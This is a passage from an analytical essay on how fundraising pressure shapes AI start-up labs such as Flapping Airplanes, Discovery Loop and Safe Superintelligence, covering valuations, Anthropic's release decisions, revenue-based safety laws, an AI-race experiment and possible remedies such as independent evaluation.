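Neither article reports a measured speed for the new framework or a result on data efficiency. A game running inside the program shows that it is flexible, but doesn't help an investor judge whether a model can learn from a thousandth of the usual text.

The framework may still be part of the research, since a learning method unlike today's could run badly on software written for today's models. Or the lab may have moved effort to work it could show sooner. In October co-founder Asher Spector told Bloomberg that 10 per cent more performance from each chip would be "tremendously economically valuable," a much more modest goal than closing a gap of 100,000 times or more. But his brother was already writing megakernels before they started the company, so the emphasis on chips may have nothing to do with fundraising. Staffing records for each project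 from before and after the lab began planning the October round would be better evidence than these public comments.

The investors may also have seen private results. Cahn writes that he has met nearly every candidate the lab interviewed, so he has presumably heard about its experiments too. But Stanciuc and UA.News mention no private demonstration or test score, so their accounts don't show whether investors paid for a discovery or for the founders.

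In these accounts, the lab hasn't promised a product by any date. Asher Spector said it plans to sell its technology "eventually" to make AI cheaper for other companies.

### Founders in place of results

In January the investors were open about how little the research plan had mattered to them. Index Ventures' *Taking Flight* opens with the claim that with some entrepreneurs "it doesn't matter what they're building." Cahn, in *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, writes that he would have wanted to back the Spectors whatever they worked on, although he also explains at length why he thinks data holds AI back. Venture firms publish such posts partly to attract other founders, so they may play down their technical checks. Even so, the posts show little sign of pressure for early results.

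The brothers, aged 25 and 26, had not built a frontier model. GV's *Better Wings* cites Prod, a start-up incubator Ben founded, whose companies had a combined valuation of more than $50 billion. An Index partner had known Asher since they were students at Harvard. Much of the founders' reputation therefore came from people in the same small circle as their investors.

GV, which Alphabet owns, also argues that backing from firms that had already funded the big AI labs "tells you everything you need to know." This argument holds only if the firms decided independently. In the example used for Safe Superintelligence, one investor's acceptance raised the chance that a project was good from 50 to 80 per cent. A second, independent acceptance would raise it to 94 per cent. If the second firm invests because the first did, the chance stays at 80 per cent, although the lab can now name two famous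 backers in its next pitch.

The October round was only partly independent of the January one. Index co-led it with Lux Capital, which isn't listed among the January investors in these accounts, and Sequoia and GV invested again. Index probably knew more about the lab's work than an outsider could, and it was risking new money at a higher price, but that price also raised the paper value of the shares it already owned.

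Discovery Loop's four founders have a far longer public record. Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals helped build Google Search, Google's AI chips and Gemini. In *Our Investment in Discovery Loop*, Jacobs and Rosenberg say that record was the main reason their firm, Radical Ventures, agreed to co-lead the round. According to Jacobs and Dean in *Jeff Dean on Launching Discovery Loop*, the founders pitched to Radical only a few weeks before they announced the company on 5 August 2026, and the slides that Dean published covered their backgrounds and past projects. The AI Corner reports that another slide listed people from Dean's Google teams who later founded AI companies, including Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence.

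At that point Discovery Loop was still looking for an office. Radical and Khosla Ventures had agreed to lead a round that would reach $1.2 billion, so the lab could have done little to make its results look better to them.

The labs' backers overlap, which is another reason not to count each round as a separate judgement. Kleiner Perkins invested in both Flapping Airplanes and Discovery Loop, and Alphabet has a stake in both if GV's investment counts as Alphabet's. LeCun, who runs his own research at AMI, is among the more than 200 individuals who invested in Discovery Loop.

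### Five thousand loops

Discovery Loop wants to automate the research cycle. An AI system proposes an experiment, runs it, learns from the result and proposes another, and thousands of these cycles can run in parallel. The lab is starting with machine learning and using the system on its own work first. In a simple case, the system might propose a new way to adjust the learning rate, train a small model with it, compare the error with the old method's, and keep the change if the error is lower.

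In an announcement on 2 December, Dean wrote that the lab had run more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops," in which AI agents work on its models, its infrastructure and parts of future projects. That is about 42 loops a day since the August launch. Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026) summarises the announcement.

The count alone is compatible with almost any amount of progress. Suppose a share s of n loops produces a lasting improvement, and each improvement multiplies performance by 1 + g. Together they multiply it by

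(1 + g)^(sn)

If 1 per cent of 5,000 loops succeed and each success adds 0.1 per cent, performance rises by 5 per cent. If 10 per cent succeed and each adds 0.5 per cent, performance rises twelvefold. If none of the changes works, a test that wrongly passes 5 per cent of useless changes will still count 250 of them as improvements.

The lab could also double the count by cutting each loop in half. To judge the system, outsiders would need to know how many changes passed a second test, how much they helped, and how much computing they used. They would also need to know what human researchers, or a program trying random changes, could achieve on the same budget.

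Dean's other figure has the same weakness. He wrote that each member of his 43-person team is "at least 10 times" more productive than people at other organisations he knows, judging by several metrics that Infobae says he didn't detail. The lab has begun sharing early results with a small group of companies, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion*, and those companies are a more promising source of evidence. If they can try the system on their own problems, they'll learn more than they could from a count of loops.

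Fundraising probably doesn't explain why the lab ran the loops, because the lead investors had committed before it ran any. Dean had expected to close the round within weeks, but it took almost four months, so some later investors may have heard about the early work. However, he said more investors wanted to join than the round had room for. His numbers may be more useful for recruiting, since the lab is still hiring, and for raising the next round.

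Automation could bring that round sooner. An automated lab can keep running experiments until it runs out of computing, while an ordinary lab is limited by its researchers' time. If each loop cost $5,000, an invented figure, the first 5,000 would have cost $25 million. Running 5,000 every week would cost $1.3 billion a year, more than the entire seed round. Alphabet's computing will cover part of the first year's needs.

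### What a fourfold step-up asks of the next round

Flapping Airplanes probably didn't need money in October, since it would have had to spend $20 million a month to use up its $180 million by then. It may have taken a good offer while investors were keen, and the billion dollars gives it more time before it has to raise money again.

The higher price means the lab will need stronger evidence later. Suppose investors think Flapping Airplanes would be worth $60 billion if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. Ignoring dilution and cash in the bank, each valuation then implies a chance of success. The last column shows how much more likely the new evidence must be if the lab will succeed than if it will fail.

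| Valuation | Implied chance of success | Strength of evidence needed for the step-up |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5bn | 2.5% | |
| $6bn | 10% | 4.3 times |
| $24bn | 40% | 6 times |
| $96bn | Above 100% | Impossible |

Investors need stronger evidence for a second fourfold rise in valuation than for the first, because the valuation already reflects the founders' reputation. A third is impossible unless investors come to expect a larger success. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab sought a roughly fourfold increase from its $12 billion valuation and failed to get it.

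The circularity that Leonis noted can fill the gap for a while, if new investors take the fourfold rise as a sign that Index and Sequoia know something they don't. Part of the rise is the new cash, though. If both valuations include the money raised, the share price rose by a factor of 3.3. Investors can also react the other way, as Peter Thiel did when he decided DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream.

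AMI Labs raised its billion dollars in one round, at a lower valuation. It sold 29 per cent of the company if the $3.5 billion valuation includes the new cash, or 22 per cent if it doesn't. Flapping Airplanes sold about 27 per cent over two rounds for slightly more money, if its valuations include the cash. Raising in stages therefore saved Flapping Airplanes' founders little ownership, and AMI has a lower valuation to beat in its next round.

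Investors who expected only small improvements from these labs could still have made money at the January price. Reflection AI pays $150 million a month for computing. If software got 10 per cent more work out of each chip, Reflection would save about $164 million a year on the same work. If Flapping Airplanes charged half of that saving and investors valued it at 20 times its revenue, it would need about nine customers of Reflection's size for the January investors to earn ten times their money before dilution. It would need about 37 for the October investors to do the same.

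Even the small improvement may not last. A speaker on a Latent Space show said the design of Nvidia's new Rubin chips "kills mega kernels" because it removes some of the waiting that made them useful. The speaker admitted needing to read more about it, and Latent Space added that some physical limits remain. But if Nvidia builds most of the gain into its chips, Flapping Airplanes will have little left to charge for, and its next investors will have to judge it on whether its models can learn from less data.

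## What fundraising pressure does to safety work

In the earlier model of visible and hidden work, a lab that has to refinance shifts its effort towards work that investors can see. This could harm safety work in three ways. The lab might move researchers and computers from safety research to capability work that makes a better demonstration. It might cut tests short to have a model ready for a pitch or a release. Or it might do all the research and testing properly, then show investors only the results that look good.

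| Possible harm | Evidence that would reveal it | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and computing leave safety work | Project and chip records from before and during a raise | The safety project had finished or failed |
| Tests end early | The original test plan, compared with the tests the lab ran | The missing tests would have added nothing |
| Investors see only good results | All the lab's results, compared with the files it gave investors | Investors asked for a summary |

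Almost all of this evidence is inside the labs, and the closest available evidence on the third harm comes from much smaller companies. For *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 early-stage American AI start-ups, in fields like healthcare, fitness and farming. Many of them valued careful science, but their investors and clients often couldn't judge it or cared more about the business. The entrepreneurs therefore used exaggerated marketing that they didn't believe, while trying to keep their own standards inside the company. This suggests that a lab can mislead investors without doing worse research. But the interviews were about exaggerated claims for AI, and no one described hiding a failed safety test.

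### Anthropic before and after ChatGPT

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. The company gave safety as its reason for existing and had no product for its first two years. In spring 2022 it trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* places the decision in the summer and says chief executive Dario Amodei knew a release could bring the company fame and fortune.

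Amodei later said he feared that a release would start an arms race and leave too little time for safety, NDTV reports. He called the decision "very commercially expensive," according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). He said this in 2026, when Anthropic could benefit from a reputation for restraint, but it fits the company's March 2023 statement that it generally didn't publish capability research, because it didn't want to speed up progress, and that it tried to be careful about demonstrating frontier capabilities.

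Anthropic could afford to wait because its first two funding rounds had brought in $704 million, or about $14 million for each of its roughly 50 employees. Its decision to wait shows that a well-funded lab can pass up a spectacular demonstration, but we can't infer from it what Anthropic would have done with six months of cash left.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In February 2023 Google was reportedly taking a stake of roughly 10 per cent in Anthropic for $300 million (Fortune 2023, citing the Financial Times for the figures). Anthropic released Claude in March. In April TechCrunch reported on an Anthropic investor pitch it had obtained, and AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023) summarises it.

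The order of events suggests that ChatGPT influenced Claude's release more than fundraising did. Google agreed to invest before Claude was out, so Anthropic didn't need a public product to get that money. Anthropic said it released Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. ChatGPT would have narrowed that gap, and releasing Claude when a similar product was already public was less likely to start a race than releasing it first.

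But Anthropic was also in the middle of a funding round. It was seeking $300 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion, and had raised only half the money when it wrote its pitch document. ChatGPT had made investors keener on chatbots, so a release now offered a financial benefit as well as a smaller risk. Either could explain a release in early 2023. Anthropic's internal messages from that winter could distinguish between the two explanations if they show whether anyone discussed investors when choosing the date.

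Anthropic's pitch to investors is evidence of what it thought would persuade them. The company planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on "Claude-next," a model ten times more powerful than any then available, and to raise $5 billion over two years. It told investors that such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles."

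In *Core views*, Anthropic had warned that competitive races could lead companies to deploy untrustworthy systems. The pitch gave anyone who believed it, including competitors who read about it in the press, a strong reason to join such a race. This is the clearest sign in Anthropic's case that fundraising worked against a safety aim. But it concerns what the company promised, and doesn't show that Anthropic moved staff away from safety or skipped a test.

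Anthropic argued for building such a model anyway. It believed that the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers couldn't study them in small ones. Some safety methods also work only on large models, such as constitutional AI, in which a model learns to criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles. Researchers need to see how each method changes as models grow, and if large models turn out to be dangerous, experiments on them are probably the only way to prove it. Anthropic acknowledged the risk that this research would speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but it also saw a serious risk that cautious researchers might end up studying only obsolete systems.

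If the argument is right, a safety lab has to keep up with the frontier, and so must keep raising money as the frontier gets more expensive. *Core views* says the computing used for the largest models had been growing tenfold each year. The argument also makes the first harm hard to detect, because a lab can describe almost any capability spending as preparation for safety research. Outsiders would need to know how much of the finished model's time goes to safety researchers.

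In *Anthropic*, Matuschak objects that the essay never discusses the incentives of the company's founders, funders and employees, all of whom will be under pressure to accelerate. He thinks a claim to resist this pressure needs a much longer defence. The pitch, which became public a month after the essay, strengthens his objection.

### What three neolabs have made public

Safe Superintelligence says it will advance capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them, according to Singh. That is a stronger promise than most labs make, but the lab's nearly empty website gave outsiders little to check it against. Singh's October 2026 account mentions no policy, outside test or system card (a developer's report on a model's risks and test results). A lab that hasn't released a model has no obvious occasion to publish a system card, but it could still explain what would make it stop a training run.

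Thinking Machines Lab delayed releasing Inkling 2 Small's weights for outside safety tests when it was reportedly about to close a funding round, which suggests that labs don't always skip safety tests while raising money. But the delay was short, and customers could already use the model through the lab's own service. The lab would face more pressure if a serious finding required it to postpone the weights until after the round closed.

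Reflection AI announced Beam before it had finished testing the model. It has published a technical report on Beam, which it said would contain its safety results. Announcing first creates a risk of the second harm, because a lab that has promised a model to investors and customers will find it embarrassing to delay. The risk is greater with open weights, since the developer can't recall them if a late test finds a problem.

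A system card or technical report helps reveal the second and third harms, because readers can see which tests are missing and which results are poor. It does little to reveal the first, since a lab could publish excellent tests of its latest model after moving half its safety researchers to work on the next one.

### Laws that depend on revenue

American states have begun to require some of this disclosure, but several of the duties depend on a company's revenue. California's frontier model law, SB 53, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's audit law also use revenue thresholds. A lab with no revenue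 falls below all of these thresholds, even if investors value it at $32 billion.

California has a shorter list of duties for developers of any size that use more than 10²⁶ operations in training. They must publish basic information about a frontier model when they release one, report critical safety incidents to the state, and let employees report serious dangers without punishment. The publication duty doesn't affect a lab that releases nothing.

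The neolabs' released models may not reach the computing threshold either. By the formula used earlier for training cost, counting only active parameters and one pass through the data, Inkling would have needed about 400 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, and Beam more than 700 trillion. Developers normally use tens of trillions. These estimates are rough because the formula leaves out reinforcement learning, which was a large part of Beam's training. Anthropic planned to train Claude-next, its billion-dollar model of 2023, with 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold.

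Safe Superintelligence could pass 10²⁶ operations once it has ten times more computing power. It would then have to report incidents, but it wouldn't need to publish a safety framework until its revenue passed $500 million. A takeover could put a lab over that threshold immediately, because the buyer's revenue would count towards it, as Nvidia's would if it bought Reflection.

### An experiment on falling behind

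Some researchers have used volunteers instead of companies to study the temptation to skip safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online and matched in pairs. Each participant ran an imaginary company and chose in every round between Safe development, which moved the company one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and earned more points. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

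A player who won or tied could still suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

Even the highest maximum left players with a strong incentive to choose Unsafe. If two players choose Safe for nine rounds, each gets nine points and half the prize, for a total of 59. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins the whole prize but runs a 10 per cent risk of a setback, for an expected total of about 99.

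Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that those who liked gambling would play less safely. Neither prediction held. The 60 and 90 per cent groups didn't differ significantly, and people's taste for risk, measured separately, didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns, which gives weaker evidence because anyone who checks enough patterns will find some by chance.

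The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. When two players were level and one had just played Safe, an Unsafe move by the other raised that player's odds of choosing Unsafe next by 83 to 90 per cent, depending on the statistical model.

The effect in the paper's title is much less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 34 per cent in one full model (p = 0.048, barely significant) and 27 per cent in the other (p = 0.113, not significant). The estimates are reversed for players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, with those further ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

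All the participants had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition made them less careful than they would have been alone. They risked only their own points, whereas an AI accident could hurt people outside the company. None had to persuade an investor. If the pattern applies to labs at all, seeing a competitor skip tests may matter more than being behind.

### When a delay can kill the company

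Economic theory gives a more direct reason to expect companies to neglect safety when money is short. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) draws on a 2017 model by Evans and Gilpatric in which a company can fail either because its results are poor or because an accident costs too much. If accidents are the main threat to its survival, the company may take more care than is best for society. If poor results are the main threat, it takes too little, because spending on safety makes failure more likely. Trout thinks many AI start-ups are in the second position, since they are using up their cash and could lose their backers if they fall behind.

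Suppose a lab has a 70 per cent chance of closing its next round. Two more months of testing would cut that to 65 per cent, because a competitor might release first, but would lower the chance of a ruinous accident from 2 to 1 per cent. The lab's chance of survival is 68.6 per cent if it skips the tests and 64.4 per cent if it runs them. After the round closes, the same tests would raise its chance of survival from 98 to 99 per cent. Managers with the same concern for safety would therefore make opposite decisions before and after the round.

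Trout cites studies, including one on airlines, that found less safe products or more workplace injuries at companies in financial distress. He notes that tight budgets could produce the same result without any fear of closure. Evans and Gilpatric's main result also assumes that a company's profits cluster around one typical value. An AI lab is more likely to succeed enormously or fail completely, and the care such a company takes can rise and fall unpredictably as it gets richer. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, although he says it didn't pay for the research.

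### Whether customers would make labs safer

Most of Trout's examples of neglected safety come from companies that already had products. He cites press reports of leading developers rushing tests for dangerous capabilities or running them only after release, and OpenAI's decision to disband the team responsible for controlling future superhuman systems. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in 2026, long after it began selling Claude, also blamed competition between developers for making safety harder to prioritise, according to Singh. A lab that uses sales to stop depending on investors may therefore face more pressure to rush its tests, because it has to release models more often.

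Customers can also push a developer towards safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that rents its model to competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so agencies will pay more for a model that makes fewer such mistakes. The developer then earns some return on its safety spending, though it may still spend too little because its customers keep part of the benefit. A lab without customers doesn't have this incentive.

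Tsoy's model covers common, minor errors and explicitly leaves out catastrophes. The difference matters because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less reason to prevent harms that are delayed, hard to trace or suffered by third parties. Having paying customers would probably make a neolab's chatbot more reliable but do little to prevent rare disasters.

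Investors might be willing to pay for safety. Safe Superintelligence raised its first $3 billion on a promise to build only a safe superintelligence, and Anthropic's 2023 pitch featured constitutional AI. Anthropic's reputation for safety has not hurt its business either. Fortune cites forecasts given to investors in which the company breaks even in 2028, two years before OpenAI, although this may be because customers like its models rather than because of its reputation for safety.

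But investors are likely to prefer some kinds of safety research to others. *Core views* distinguishes work that makes models more helpful, honest and harmless from work that checks whether they really are. The first kind often makes a better product, while the second can produce bad news. Anthropic wrote that if safety proved impossible, its job would be to collect the evidence and "sound the alarm." A lab that found such evidence just before a funding round would have a strong incentive to keep it quiet. Selling safety to investors therefore gives less protection to research that might stop the company than to research that improves a product.

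Another defence of pre-product labs, that an unreleased model can't harm users, is largely true of misuse by the public, and a lab without a launch date doesn't have to rush to meet one. But a model could still cause harm if it is stolen or if the lab uses it internally, as Discovery Loop does when its agents work on its own infrastructure. Secrecy also keeps away outsiders who might find a flaw.

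At least one investor treats the lack of scrutiny as an attraction. In *The Rise of Neolabs and The Talent Squeeze*, Likomanova, head of talent at Radical Ventures, writes that older labs have to cope with "growing safety and regulatory demands" while neolabs are "experimenting rapidly in stealth." She also says that some founders leave the older labs because they want to give alignment research more priority. Her post is about hiring, not investment terms, but it presents safety demands as a burden that new labs are lucky to avoid. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors will insist on them.

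### Possible remedies

Giving a lab more money at the start lets it run longer before a delayed test threatens its survival, but it can also keep bad research going, as it seems to have done at the cash-rich drug companies. Requiring labs to hold a minimum reserve would be worse. Trout points out that a company can't spend money it has to keep, so the requirement brings it closer to closure, though Evans and Gilpatric favour such a rule.

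A narrower promise might work better. Investors could agree in advance to cover a lab's costs for three months if an outside evaluator recommends a delay. For Reflection, this would commit investors to $450 million for the SpaceX bill alone. The lab would have less reason to fear the evaluator, but investors would need to make sure the lab couldn't use the money to pay for an ordinary setback.

Tying a tranche of funding to safety results is risky because it can reward a lab for testing less thoroughly. Suppose investors will pay $500 million if tests find no dangerous flaw, and the model has an even chance of having one. A thorough test finds an existing flaw 80 per cent of the time, and a quick test finds it 30 per cent of the time. The lab has a 60 per cent chance of being paid with the thorough test and an 85 per cent chance with the quick one, so choosing the quick test raises its expected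 payment by $125 million. Investors can avoid this by paying when an independent team has completed an agreed set of tests, whatever the team finds. They would then have to decide separately what to do about a bad result.

Trout would prefer compulsory insurance against catastrophes, ideally from one specialised insurer that the main developers own together. An insurer has no stake in which lab wins the race and can refuse to cover one that skips basic precautions. He expects this to set a minimum standard of safety, not an ideal one. The premiums would add to a lab's cash spending. His proposal is designed for a few large developers, so a law that defined those by revenue would again leave out the neolabs.

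Independent checks address selective disclosure most directly. An evaluator could agree on the tests before seeing any results, then report all the results, including failures, to every investor considering the round. The lab could still keep its methods secret. Later investors would then have full results, which they can't get from Nvidia's private look at Safe Superintelligence. Anthropic, which competes for money, said in *Core views* that it planned to let an outside organisation evaluate the capabilities and safety of its models.

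Such evaluations are voluntary for a lab below the legal thresholds, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little evidence on how well voluntary safety measures work over the long term. A lab could also drop the evaluator when a bad result would hurt its next funding round. To prevent that, investors would have to write the evaluation into the terms of the current round, while the lab still needs them to sign.
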